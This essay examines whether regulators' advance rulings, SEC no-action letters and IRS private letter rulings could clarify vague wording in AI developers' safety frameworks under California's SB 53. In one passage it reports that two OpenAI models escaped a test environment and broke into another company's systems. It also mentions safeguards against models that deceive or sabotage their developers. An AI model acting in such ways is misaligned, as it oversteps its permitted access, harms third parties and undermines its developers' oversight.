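# Advance rulings and no-action letters for AI safety commitments before a model is released

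## What is an advance ruling, and why would an AI developer want one?

An advance ruling is a public authority's official answer, given to one party before it acts, on how a rule applies to the facts that party has set out. Tax offices, securities regulators and competition authorities all give such answers, under different names and with very different legal force. The best-known American forms are the no-action letters of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the private letter rulings of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

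Advance rulings and no-action letters exist because rules use general words. A statute may require "reasonable" care or "adequate" disclosure, and a company must decide what that means before launching a product. The enforcer decides later, sometimes years later, when it knows how things turned out. If the two readings differ, the company bears the consequences. A lawyer's opinion helps but doesn't bind the agency. Holding the product back avoids the risk but may be unnecessary, since the enforcer might never have objected. The company's remaining option is to ask the enforcer before launch.

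According to the SEC's brief description for investors, a person or company unsure whether a product, service or action would break federal securities law can ask the agency's staff for a no-action letter. The staff usually restate the request, analyze the facts and the law, and, if they agree to the request, say they would not recommend enforcement. Their answer covers only the facts in the request, and they keep the right to change their position. Lawyers call it reliance when a company acts on such an answer expecting it to protect the company from later enforcement. How safe reliance is varies a great deal from one type of ruling or letter to another.

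### How the devices differ

The value of one of these documents to the requester (the person or company that asks for it) depends on who issued it, what it contains and whom it binds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sets out these distinctions in a regulation. eCFR's *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, part of the online federal code, contains the text and is a convenient example because the definitions appear side by side.

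A no-action letter differs from an agency ruling in who issues it. At the CFTC, the staff of a single division or of the general counsel's office sign the letter, and it represents only that office's position. It does not bind the commissioners or the staff of other divisions. When the agency itself issues a ruling, no higher level of the agency can take a different position.

In a no-action letter, staff promise only that their own office will not recommend enforcement if the requester carries out its plan as described. They can promise this without believing that the plan is lawful. In an interpretive letter, staff explain what the rule means, so a company that wants to learn its obligations needs this kind of letter.

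The best result for a requester is a binding reading, which the issuing body must follow in dealing with that requester as long as the stated facts hold. The CFTC's no-action and interpretive letters fall short of this because they bind only the office that wrote them, not the whole agency. Only the named beneficiary may rely on a CFTC no-action letter, while other people may also rely on an interpretive letter. SEC staff, however, sometimes let third parties with substantially similar facts rely on a no-action letter. The CFTC cautions that the label its staff gives a letter determines which kind it is, even if a publisher calls it something else.

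| Device | Who issues it | Content | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Agency staff | Staff would not recommend enforcement against the conduct described | At the CFTC, only the issuing office |
| Interpretive letter | Agency staff | What a rule means | At the CFTC, only the issuing office |
| Private letter ruling | IRS | How tax law applies to one taxpayer's stated facts | The IRS, towards that taxpayer, on conditions |
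| Business review letter | US Justice Department | Whether the department presently intends to challenge proposed conduct under antitrust law | A statement of present intention only |
| Advisory opinion | An agency | A formal answer to a company's question about proposed conduct | Varies with the statute |
| Declaratory ruling | An agency, by formal decision | How a law or rule applies to stated facts | The agency, where the statute so provides |

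Several instruments resemble advance rulings but serve a different purpose. General guidance is written for everyone and is not based on any one company's facts, so a company can read all of it and still not know how it applies to its own plan.

An exemption changes the rule for whoever receives it. The CFTC's exemptive letter does this, and it binds the Commission as well as the staff. Staff may issue one only where the Commission has the power to exempt and has delegated that power to their division. Staff letters that only explain a rule do not bind the Commission, which is a little odd given that staff can bind it by lifting the rule.

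An advance ruling also differs from a licence, which a company must have before it acts. A company may go ahead without asking for a ruling, or after asking and getting no answer, though under the CFTC regulation silence does not count as approval.

Except in extraordinary circumstances, CFTC staff answer questions only about a proposed transaction or activity. They decline hypothetical questions, although a requester may present alternative versions of its plan. By that standard, an AI company would have to ask about its plan to release a particular model, rather than what "deployment" means in general.

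### What AI developers have promised, and in what words

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer typically names the dangers it tests for, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking, sets capability thresholds, and describes the safeguards it will apply to a model that reaches them. The developer's safety commitments are its statements of what it will or will not do under given conditions.

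These documents began as voluntary policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gave them legal force from January 2026. The statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover but lets the company decide most of the substance. The framework addresses the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

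*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), explains that a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also penalises developers that don't follow their own frameworks, and it requires those frameworks to be more detailed. Because the law holds each company to a framework the company wrote itself, the meaning of that framework's wording has become a question of law.

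Many of those sentences are loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Much of the shortfall reflects missing content, and the benchmark is demanding for a young field, but vague wording also contributed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For serious steps such as pausing development, most companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would find it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments, and that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear.

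OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53, follows the same pattern. OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate" safeguards that bring risk to "acceptable levels". If the remaining risk is too high, it will not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI does not quantify any of these terms. It describes deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

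A dispute over wording arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In its safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its older Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that these safeguards included protections against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and that OpenAI had not put those protections in place.

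OpenAI answered that it owed those protections only where high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company also called its own wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office, which enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, a problem that an official reading of the phrase would not have solved.

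A second example concerns the top cybersecurity level, "Critical". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical level. He nevertheless pointed out, as Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported, that the threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels", and that the ones in this attack might not qualify. The Preparedness Framework is voluntary. But OpenAI used the same phrase for the highest cyber tier in its Frontier Governance Framework, so the uncertainty has moved into the document that SB 53 makes enforceable. (In both documents a model can also qualify by another route, through a novel attack strategy that it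 carries out alone.)

It can even be unclear which document binds a company. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI makes a similar distinction, but also writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of assessing its newest models only under the Preparedness Framework and never assigning the risk tiers set out in the legally required one. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI sets out tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but it commits to estimating risks with them "where appropriate and practicable", a phrase that a state lawyer and a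 company lawyer would probably interpret differently.

A developer can rewrite an unclear safety document instead of going to a regulator. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rewriting is often the better remedy for a badly drafted sentence, and Johnston's group argued in February that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. But a company that narrows a safety promise just before a launch has to defend the change in public. It may also be unsure whether the change is material, because the statute does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted. And rewriting the document doesn't help when the unclear wording is in the statute.

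A developer's main motive for seeking an advance ruling is probably to avoid being publicly accused of breaking the law in the week of a launch, with no official answer to point to. The fine alone would hardly justify the effort, since a single maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

### Three sample questions

Three questions of the kind a developer might bring to a regulator help to test what the existing devices can do.

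The definition question is whether paid early access for selected customers counts as "deployment", because a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, deploying means making a model available to a third party for use, among other things, unless this is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Early customers pay to use the model, and the developer learns from watching them, so it is unclear which purpose is primary and whether the developer's or the customer's purpose decides. OpenAI's framework doesn't define the word, and in one passage OpenAI applies it to internal use, which the statutory definition leaves out. Other words for release raise the same difficulty. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that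 Anthropic had paused the "general release" of new advanced models. If a developer put that phrase into a framework, it would have to decide whether sales to ten chosen customers broke the promise.

The classification question is whether further training has made an existing model "substantially modified", in which case the developer must publish a new transparency report. SB 53 lets the developer set the test but requires it to describe in its framework how it decides. OpenAI comes closest to doing this in a passage on European rules, which says it will update its reports when further training makes a model's capabilities "materially change", but "materially" is no more precise than "substantially".

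Both resemble what advance rulings usually decide. The developer can state who gets access, at what price and on what terms, or how much training it added and how the test scores changed. An official then decides whether the word applies to those facts, much as a tax office decides whether a payment is income.

The adequacy question is whether a model's safeguards are "sufficient" for its level of risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the phrase without giving a test for it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to determine which arguments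 are adequate.

Deciding in advance whether safeguards are adequate would be hard even if the language were precise. An advance ruling relies on the requester's statement of the facts, and here the central fact in dispute is whether the safeguards will hold against attackers who have not yet tried them. If the developer states that they will, a ruling based on that statement adds nothing. If the developer does not, agency staff have to test the model or judge other people's tests. A CFTC letter, by contrast, relies only on the requester's own account and a signed certificate that the material facts in it are true and complete.

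## How does an SEC no-action letter work, and how far can its recipient rely on it?

SEC staff, like those at the CFTC, work mainly from the requester's account of the facts. No statute requires them to answer requests, but they have done so for decades. Many people in the securities business treat a favourable letter as permission, though legally it is much less than that.

Lockhart, a law professor at the University of Utah, studied the no-action process in 1969 and 1970 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. His *SEC No-Action Letters* concentrates on the Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews company filings and at the time wrote about 80% of the SEC's no-action letters. He interviewed officials, read Commission minutes and staff memos, sampled several hundred letters and sent a questionnaire to 43 staff lawyers.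 Only ten replied, so his figures on how staff reached their decisions are rough.

### From the first call to the reply

A request can begin with a phone call. On a 2012 web page, the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance promised to call back within one business day, and asked lawyers to research the question first and send in their findings. In Lockhart's time, the division's chief counsel's office took 75 to 100 calls a week. Staff used the calls to identify the legal problem and sometimes warned a caller that a plan looked unacceptable, but they generally didn't approve plans over the phone.

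A company must request a no-action letter in writing. The SEC's *Procedures Applicable to Requests for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* (1980) requires the request to name the companies and people involved, identify the part of the statute at issue and give all the facts that staff need to reach a conclusion. The request should address the current situation, not every situation that might arise later. It must also explain why there is a problem and give the writer's opinion on the answer, with reasons. The requester's lawyers therefore do much of the legal work, and staff decide whether they can accept the analysis.

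Staff won't answer hypothetical questions, and the SEC's *Procedures Utilized by the Division of Corporation Finance for Rendering Informal Advice* (1980) lists other matters on which the division does not express a view. Staff also decline to say whether somebody has "control" of a company, which they regard as a question of fact that depends on all the circumstances of a relationship. Whether an AI model's safeguards are "sufficient" depends on circumstances in a similar way, and officials who took the same approach would probably decline to answer that too.

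When Lockhart wrote, a staff lawyer first searched the SEC's files on the company for past violations and for anything that contradicted the request. The lawyer then drafted a reply for a senior colleague, who reversed the recommended outcome in 30% to 40% of cases. The staff lawyers put the figure below 5%, perhaps because one of the two senior reviewers seldom discussed his changes with them. Staff rarely asked for proof of what the requester had told them, such as a doctor's certificate, a cancelled cheque or a copy of an employment contract.

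If the letter left out important facts, staff wrote or telephoned to ask for them, which gave the requester a chance to change its plan. The requester's own lawyer usually proposed the change, and staff seldom forced one by threatening refusal. But the Commission once rejected a plan to sell 692,050 shares, more than a fifth of the company's stock, and indicated that it would allow 100,000 if the applicant withdrew the request "of their own volition" and submitted a new one. Redrafting is still normal, and requesters indicate on the SEC's *Corporation Finance Submission Form for No-Action, Interpretive and Exemptive Letters* whether a request is new or revised.

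Under an SEC rule reprinted by CustomsMobile, a requester who asks for temporary confidentiality and is refused has 30 days to withdraw the letter. If the requester withdraws it, the SEC sends no reply and publishes nothing, so nobody can count the failed requests from the published letters alone.

SEC staff replied fairly quickly in 1969. They sent about half of the favourable replies and 70% of the refusals within a month or so. A fifth of the favourable replies took more than two months, usually because staff had asked for more information.

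The reply is short. Since 1980 the division has often written its position on the last page of the requester's letter, or on an attached sheet, without restating the facts. Lockhart collected the standard wordings. In a favourable letter, staff wrote that "this Division will not recommend any action to the Commission" if the client sold the shares as described. In a refusal, they wrote that they were "unable to conclude" that the client could sell without registering the shares. The SEC occasionally attached a condition. For example, the Commission approved one letter provided that the applicant agreed not to buy a certain class of shares in future.

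### Why staff don't call a plan lawful

The SEC staff who write a no-action letter promise only what their own office will recommend, because they can't decide on enforcement themselves. As the SEC's *Informal Guidance Program for Small Entities* (1997) explains, the Division of Enforcement investigates possible violations and advises the Commission, which decides whether to bring a case. The staff who write the letter also haven't established the facts, so they have no firm basis for declaring anyone's conduct legal.

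In one of Lockhart's sample wordings, staff wrote that the legal basis for a sale was "not free from doubt" but that they would recommend no action because the client held so few shares. They would have had to resolve that doubt to give an opinion that the sale was lawful.

SEC staff can refuse a no-action letter even when they agree with the applicant's reading of the law. One applicant wanted to sell shares that he had held for the normally required period, and the division agreed that his reading was "correct". It still refused him a letter because another SEC office suspected that the company was a shell and some of its promoters had broken securities law before. After three replies without reasons, he threatened to sell some of the shares and invite the SEC's enforcement staff to watch.

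An SEC speech of August 1970 distinguished interpretive letters from no-action letters in the same way as the CFTC's regulation, but the distinction was less clear in practice. George Michaely, a former chief counsel of the division, wrote that readers often couldn't tell which kind they were reading, and that the official who wrote the letter wasn't always sure either. The division also rarely explained the law in detail. Of 322 letters it sent during a period in April 1969, 218 were no-action letters, and only seven discussed a question of interpretation at any length.

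Suppose California officials had a similar procedure, and wrote that they would take no action if a developer gave paying customers access to a model before publishing its transparency report. The developer could go ahead with less worry, but it still wouldn't know whether that access counts as "deployment" under SB 53, and it would have to ask again if it changed the terms.

### What a recipient can count on

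Lockhart found that even when a seller held a favourable letter, enforcement staff felt free to investigate the sale until they had established that it matched the request. A company that holds a letter may still have to show that it did what its request described.

The Commission has never accepted that the letters bind it. In October 1970, when it announced that it would publish them, it warned that staff responses were "subject to reconsideration" and that nobody should treat them as "precedents binding on the Commission". In its 1997 policy statement, it said that it "reserves the right to act contrary to staff advice". According to a footnote, if the government takes action against a small business, the advice the business received may count as evidence on whether a proposed penalty is reasonable, but this won't help a large AI company.

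In practice, according to Lockhart, the Commission treated the assurance in a no-action letter as binding, whatever it said officially. This is easy to believe, since people would soon stop asking the staff for advice if the Commission went after those who followed it. But a custom protects a company less than a legal right would, particularly when the company's product has just caused a public scandal.

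A requester can ask for the Commission's own view. Under an SEC rule that Lockhart quotes, staff generally refer questions to the Commission if they are of substantial importance and are novel or highly complex, and the Commission may give an informal view. Between May 1967 and May 1968, it considered 45 requests and overruled its staff in four. In three of those, it stopped a sale that staff had wanted to allow. Those decisions came before any letter went out, so no recipient lost protection, but they show that the staff's view did not always predict the Commission's.

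The Commission can also effectively adopt a staff position as its own by citing the letter with approval while making a rule, as the SEC explained in 1997.

When Lockhart wrote, in about 1972, no-action letters had hardly any established force in court. No court had decided whether a letter could estop the SEC, which means preventing the agency from going back on its word because that would be too unfair. The letters had occasionally mattered in disputes about other questions, such as whether a transfer agent, which keeps a company's register of shareholders, had to record a new owner.

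A refusal could harm the person who asked more than a favourable letter would have helped. An SEC lawyer thought that in the criminal case *United States v. Wolfson*, the defendant's disregard of a staff refusal might have helped to establish that he broke the law wilfully. Asking too early was also risky. The law on resales depended partly on whether the owner had originally bought the shares as an investment, and in one case the SEC's staff took an owner's repeated early requests for a letter as a sign that he had not.

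SEC chairman Jay Clayton restated the official position on 13 September 2018. He called staff views, explicitly including answers to specific requests for help, "nonbinding" and said that they created no enforceable rights or obligations for anyone, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Chairman Clayton Issues Statement About SEC Staff Views*. A commentator in Locke Lord's *The Meaning of the SEC Chairman's Statement Regarding Staff Views* (2018) thought that Clayton had merely formalised what everyone already understood. However, the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Chair, Banking Agencies Clarify Role and Force of Staff* (2018) noted that the statement accompanied the withdrawal of two no-action letters about proxy advisory firms, which advise investors on how to vote their shares.

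The SEC withdraws no-action letters often enough to keep a list. The SEC's *Division of Investment Management* (2025), an inventory dated 6 May 2025, covers letters and other staff statements on investment funds and advisers. On one day in November 2022, the division withdrew or cut back more than 50 letters about advertising, some of which dated from 1971. Most entries in the inventory cite a new rule or another Commission release, so the division seems to have acted in those cases because the law had changed, which recipients could usually have anticipated.

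Some letters were in effect for much less time. One sent to the fund manager Fidelity in September 2017 lasted two years. The division withdrew a 2010 letter about takeover defences in 2020, citing only a new statement by its own staff. The division warns that the list isn't complete, so a company can't assume that a letter missing from it is still in effect.

Staff also changed position on crypto assets in 2025, this time in the industry's favour. K&L Gates' *Crypto in 2026* (2026) reports that they withdrew a 2019 statement that had kept brokers from holding digital securities for customers. In September they issued a no-action letter that let state-chartered trust companies count as banks when holding digital assets. Later staff could reverse these changes in much the same way.

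### How often staff refused, and what critics disliked

Lockhart found that about 40% of replies in a sample of 351 letters from early 1969 were unfavourable, though he called the figure rough. The division was then producing about 5,000 no-action letters a year. Roughly four-fifths concerned whether people who had bought shares privately, without the disclosures that a public sale requires, could resell them.

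The answer depended on whether the owners had bought the shares "with a view to" distributing them to the public. Staff therefore had to judge from a letter what an owner had intended when buying. They relied on outward signs, counting a quick resale against the owner and an unexpected illness or lost job in the owner's favour. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty applying SB 53's "primary purpose" test for deployment.

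Judging purpose in this way produced some strange results. Staff let one applicant sell 225,000 shares, some acquired less than 15 months earlier, but refused to let another sell 5,006 shares after about 16 months. Both apparently claimed to have lost their jobs unexpectedly, and neither of the staff's letters gave reasons. The staff lawyers who answered the questionnaire estimated that considerations outside the legal test decided between 37% and 45% of cases. In one such case, the Commission overruled its staff and allowed a sale after administration officials warned that a refusal could lead to job losses. However, Lockhart found little sign that letters from members of Congress changed outcomes.

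One practitioner complained that "you get 'no-action' letters in the clear cases" and struggle to get them when you really need them. People kept requesting letters because brokers insisted on them. A broker who sold unregistered shares risked losing his registration, and the Commission had warned that a private lawyer's opinion might not protect him. SEC investigators also tended to ask why a doubtful sale had no letter in the file. For these sales, a voluntary service had become almost a licence. The same could happen with AI if investors, insurers or large customers began to expect a letter before each release.

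Lockhart admired the process on the whole, but thought the SEC had let it turn into a clearinghouse for routine sales, which took up the time of some of its best lawyers. He also objected to the lack of reasons and to how much discretion the staff had. Applicants usually didn't learn that they could ask the Commission to review a refusal. When somebody did ask, staff sometimes reversed themselves instead of referring a close question to the Commission, which favoured applicants whose lawyers knew to ask. He wanted the SEC to publish its working interpretations and list the discretionary factors that staff considered. Lewis Lowenfels, who studied the published letters in 1971, supported most of these recommendations.

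The Administrative Conference (ACUS) based its recommendation, *SEC No-Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act of 1933*, on Lockhart's report. The recommendation called the process "an outstanding example of administrative accessibility and pragmatism" and urged the SEC to put its interpretations and policies into rules as far as it could. The SEC did this for resales in 1972 with Rule 144, which set more objective conditions. Staff then stopped issuing no-action letters on resales of newly acquired shares, though they would still explain the rule. Lockhart's refusal rate is more than half a century old and mostly concerns resales, so it is no guide to how a request about a new technology would fare today.

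### A worked example: the DoubleZero letter

The DoubleZero Foundation, based in the Cayman Islands, supports a network that pools spare capacity on private fibre-optic cables. The network mainly serves blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together and that depend on fast connections. Users pay for access with a digital token called 2Z. The network pays tokens to the firms that supply the cable capacity and to others that calculate the payments and maintain the network's records.

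The foundation needed to know whether handing out these tokens amounted to selling securities. If it did, the foundation would have to register them with the SEC, which is slow and expensive. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Relief for DePIN DoubleZero*, DoubleZero asked staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement if it made the payments without registering them or registering the token as a class of shares.

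The legal question comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* Under its test, an arrangement is an "investment contract", and so a security, if people

1. invest money
2. in a common enterprise
3. with a reasonable expectation of profits
4. that come from the entrepreneurial or managerial efforts of others.

All four elements must be present, and DoubleZero focused on the fourth. It argued that the cable suppliers earned their tokens through their own work, since they had to connect their fibre, maintain it and meet performance standards. The record-keepers also earned their tokens by doing the work themselves. The foundation gave grants, talked to policymakers and helped new suppliers join, but it described this as secondary to the daily running of the network. Pryor Cashman's *No Trouble for DoubleZero* adds that a fixed formula set the payments, so the foundation had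 no control over who earned what.

DoubleZero also had to address the possibility that people would buy tokens from one another hoping the price would rise. It said that people would mostly buy them to use the network, and that its publicity had been and "always will be" educational and factual.

Staff granted the request on 29 September 2025, four days after the date on DoubleZero's letter. The quick reply suggests that the two sides had already discussed the substance. As Morrison Foerster pointed out, staff gave no legal analysis of their own. A lawyer for another network can therefore read DoubleZero's arguments but can't tell which persuaded the staff, or whether the staff just saw little harm in the plan.

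The relief applies only to the payments that DoubleZero described. The Block's *SEC grants DePIN project DoubleZero no-action relief over token distribution* (2025) summed up the condition as keeping the transfers automatic and tied to the token's use. The statement about publicity is also a promise about the future, although it appears in a description of the facts. If the foundation began advertising 2Z as an investment, or took over running the network, it could no longer be sure that the letter covered it.

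Before this, crypto companies had been wary of asking for no-action letters. Morrison Foerster lists three earlier letters for digital tokens, the latest from November 2020. Axios' *SEC issues rare "no-action" letter for crypto token* (2025) reported that the SEC had long invited crypto companies to "come in and talk to us", but people in the industry complained that doing so only brought enforcement actions. AI developers would probably be just as wary if the officials who answered their questions shared an office with those who impose penalties.

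SEC staff issued another crypto letter, for the Fuse token, on 24 November 2025. Fallon, Wink and colleagues (2025) overstate its effect in *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for Fuse Crypto Token* when they write that transactions in the token "will not be considered to involve securities requiring registration". The staff said they would not recommend enforcement, but the Commission could still disagree, as Fallon, Wink and colleagues make clear elsewhere.

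An AI developer with a similar letter on paid early access would have to stick to the plan it had described. The letter would be of little use if the developer had told the regulator it wanted to evaluate the model, but its sales team then signed up hundreds of ordinary customers.

### When staff stop answering

A week before the Fuse letter, the same division had ended most of another long-established service, which dealt with shareholder proposals. Rule 14a-8 requires companies, within limits, to include shareholders' proposals in the materials they send out before a shareholder vote. A company that wants to leave one out must notify the SEC. For many years, companies had also asked staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement over the omission, and staff had replied.

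SEC staff had refused to give their views before, on a smaller scale. In 2015, they declined for one season to comment on one of the grounds for excluding a shareholder proposal while they reviewed that ground at the chair's request (SEC, *Division of Corporation Finance Will Express No Views*, 2015). On 17 November 2025, they announced that they would not respond to most requests for the season from October 2025 to September 2026, citing a long government shutdown, a backlog of other filings and the ample guidance companies already had (SEC, 2025). *SEC Staff Narrows Review of Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (Goldberg, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) described this as a significant procedural shift.

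Staff made an exception for claims that a proposal was not a proper subject for shareholders under state law, but nobody used it all season. A company relying on any other ground could still get a letter if it, or its lawyer, stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. Staff then replied that they would not object, based solely on that statement and without assessing the company's argument.

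The new approach also applied to companies that had asked before October and were still waiting for an answer. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (January 2026) urged the SEC to reverse the approach by the end of the season.

In the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), dated 14 August, the division said instead that it would no longer respond to any of these requests "unless and until the Division announces otherwise". It dropped both the exception and the letters based on the company's own statement. The change took effect immediately, and the division that oversees investment funds adopted much the same policy. The staff needed no one's permission, because the rule had never required them to reply.

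Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had prepared companies for the decision in a July speech. *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Withdraws Indefinitely from the Shareholder Proposal Process* (Briggs, Duru and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as calling the past season a "proof of concept". He argued that companies and shareholders had managed without the staff, and that he could hardly order the staff back to a "tedious, and evidently ineffectual, task" while more important filings waited. Companies must still tell the SEC when they leave a proposal out and explain why. They now decide for themselves whether the law allows them to exclude it, and a shareholder who disagrees can challenge that decision.

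The SEC may next rescind the rule itself. It proposed doing so on 16 September, taking the view that the rule exceeds its legal authority, according to the fact sheet *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). Rescission would leave the matter to state law and each company's governing documents.

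## What makes an IRS private letter ruling binding on the tax authority?

A taxpayer with a private letter ruling is much safer than a company with an SEC no-action letter. SEC staff can't bind the Commission, and they can stop answering requests altogether. The IRS also chooses which questions it answers, but it has published the conditions under which it will revoke a ruling, and a revocation usually applies only to the future. Most of this protection comes from the agency's own procedures, though, and the tax code doesn't forbid the IRS to revoke a ruling.

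Revenue Procedure 2026-1, published in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), contains the procedures for private letter rulings. Lawyers in the agency's Office of Chief Counsel write the rulings, while separate field offices examine tax returns. A taxpayer can request a ruling on a planned transaction, or on a completed one before filing the return that covers it. IRS employees may discuss a tax question informally, but these discussions don't bind the agency.

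### What the taxpayer must send

The taxpayer must state all the facts of the transaction and the business reasons for it, and enclose the contracts and other relevant documents. It must also explain how the facts bear on the question, so it can't attach a long contract and leave the staff to find the relevant clause. It must disclose whether the IRS has already ruled on a similar issue for the taxpayer or a related company, and whether either has made an earlier request that produced no ruling. These disclosures make it harder to try the same question on a different official.

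The taxpayer then declares, under penalty of perjury, that the request contains all the relevant facts and that they are true. The taxpayer's lawyer can't sign this declaration. For a company, an officer must sign who knows the facts personally and whose job is not limited to obtaining the ruling. At an AI company, that would probably be an executive who oversaw the safety tests rather than someone from the policy team.

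The request must also give the taxpayer's view of the right answer, cite the authorities that support it and state whether the law is uncertain. The IRS "strongly" encourages, but doesn't require, the taxpayer to discuss any contrary authority or state that there is none. But in a complex or novel case, staff may ask for contrary authorities and may refuse to rule if the taxpayer doesn't supply them. The taxpayer must also identify any pending legislation that could affect its plan.

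Congress requires the IRS to charge for rulings. The fee is payable in advance and varies by type of request, based on the average time and difficulty involved. The IRS generally keeps the fee, but may give a refund if it issues no ruling. Preparing the request also takes time. The IRS estimates that about 4,000 people and companies a year spend an average of 80 hours each on paperwork under the procedure, which also covers changes of accounting method.

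### From filing to decision

The responsible branch contacts the taxpayer within 21 days of receiving the request and, if it can, says whether it will recommend the requested ruling, an adverse ruling or no ruling. Staff may mention minor changes to the plan that would produce a favourable ruling, but they won't suggest precise changes that would materially alter the plan's form. If staff need more information, the taxpayer has 21 days to send it. If the taxpayer misses that deadline without an extension, staff close the case, and the taxpayer must pay a second fee to reopen it.

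The taxpayer is entitled to one conference, normally with someone who has authority to sign the ruling. The officials explain their tentative decision and the reasons for it, and the taxpayer can respond. Nobody may record the meeting, and the taxpayer has no right to appeal the branch's decision to a more senior official. Near the end of the ruling process, staff sometimes ask the taxpayer to draft the ruling to save time.

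The IRS doesn't promise an answer by any particular date. It normally takes requests in the order they arrive and handles one early only in rare cases, such as when a company faces a hostile takeover it couldn't have anticipated. It won't expedite a request just because the company chose a closing date without allowing time for a ruling. Under the same rule, an AI developer that announced a launch date and then asked for a quick answer would probably not get one.

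A taxpayer can withdraw its request at any time before the IRS signs the ruling. If the ruling will be adverse, staff tell the taxpayer by phone or in person and normally allow ten days to withdraw. The SEC also lets requesters withdraw, but withdrawing from the IRS is riskier because the Chief Counsel's office generally notifies the officials who would examine the taxpayer's return, and may give them its views on the issue. It generally doesn't notify them if the taxpayer confirms in writing that it has abandoned the transaction, or if staff hadn't yet formed an adverse opinion.

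The IRS holds preliminary meetings only with taxpayers who identify themselves and intend to request a ruling. If a taxpayer doesn't follow up with a request, the IRS may tell its examiners what the taxpayer raised. An AI developer would want to know whether its regulator had a similar rule before contacting it.

### Questions the IRS won't answer

The IRS publishes a list of matters on which it ordinarily won't rule, many of them "because of the factual nature of the matter involved". The IRS list includes whether

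- an employee's compensation is "reasonable in amount"
- a house is the taxpayer's principal residence
- the main purpose of a swimming pool is the owner's medical care
- the executors of an estate are taking an unreasonably long time to settle it
- a company has a genuine business purpose for splitting off a subsidiary.

Tax officials do have to decide such things when they examine a return, when they can go through the accounts, compare salaries or ask how often a pool is used. Even a complete letter from the taxpayer is a poor substitute for these checks.

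This list, like the SEC staff's refusal to say who has "control" of a company, suggests that officials would decline to rule on adequacy even if a developer swore to every test result. The "primary purpose" test for early access would raise the same problem as the one for the swimming pool.

The IRS has found ways around some of these difficulties. It won't decide whether a taxpayer is engaged in a trade or business, but it will accept the taxpayer's statement that it is and rule on what follows. It will rule on a company's business purpose only when the issue is legal rather than factual. It won't say whether a change in a charity's activities endangers its tax exemption, but it may say whether the new activities would further a charitable purpose.

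A developer could likewise declare that the main purpose of early access is evaluation, and ask whether the access still falls outside "deployment" when the customers pay. The official would then answer a question of law. The developer would bear the risk that its declaration was wrong, and readers of the ruling would need to understand that the official hadn't checked the declaration.

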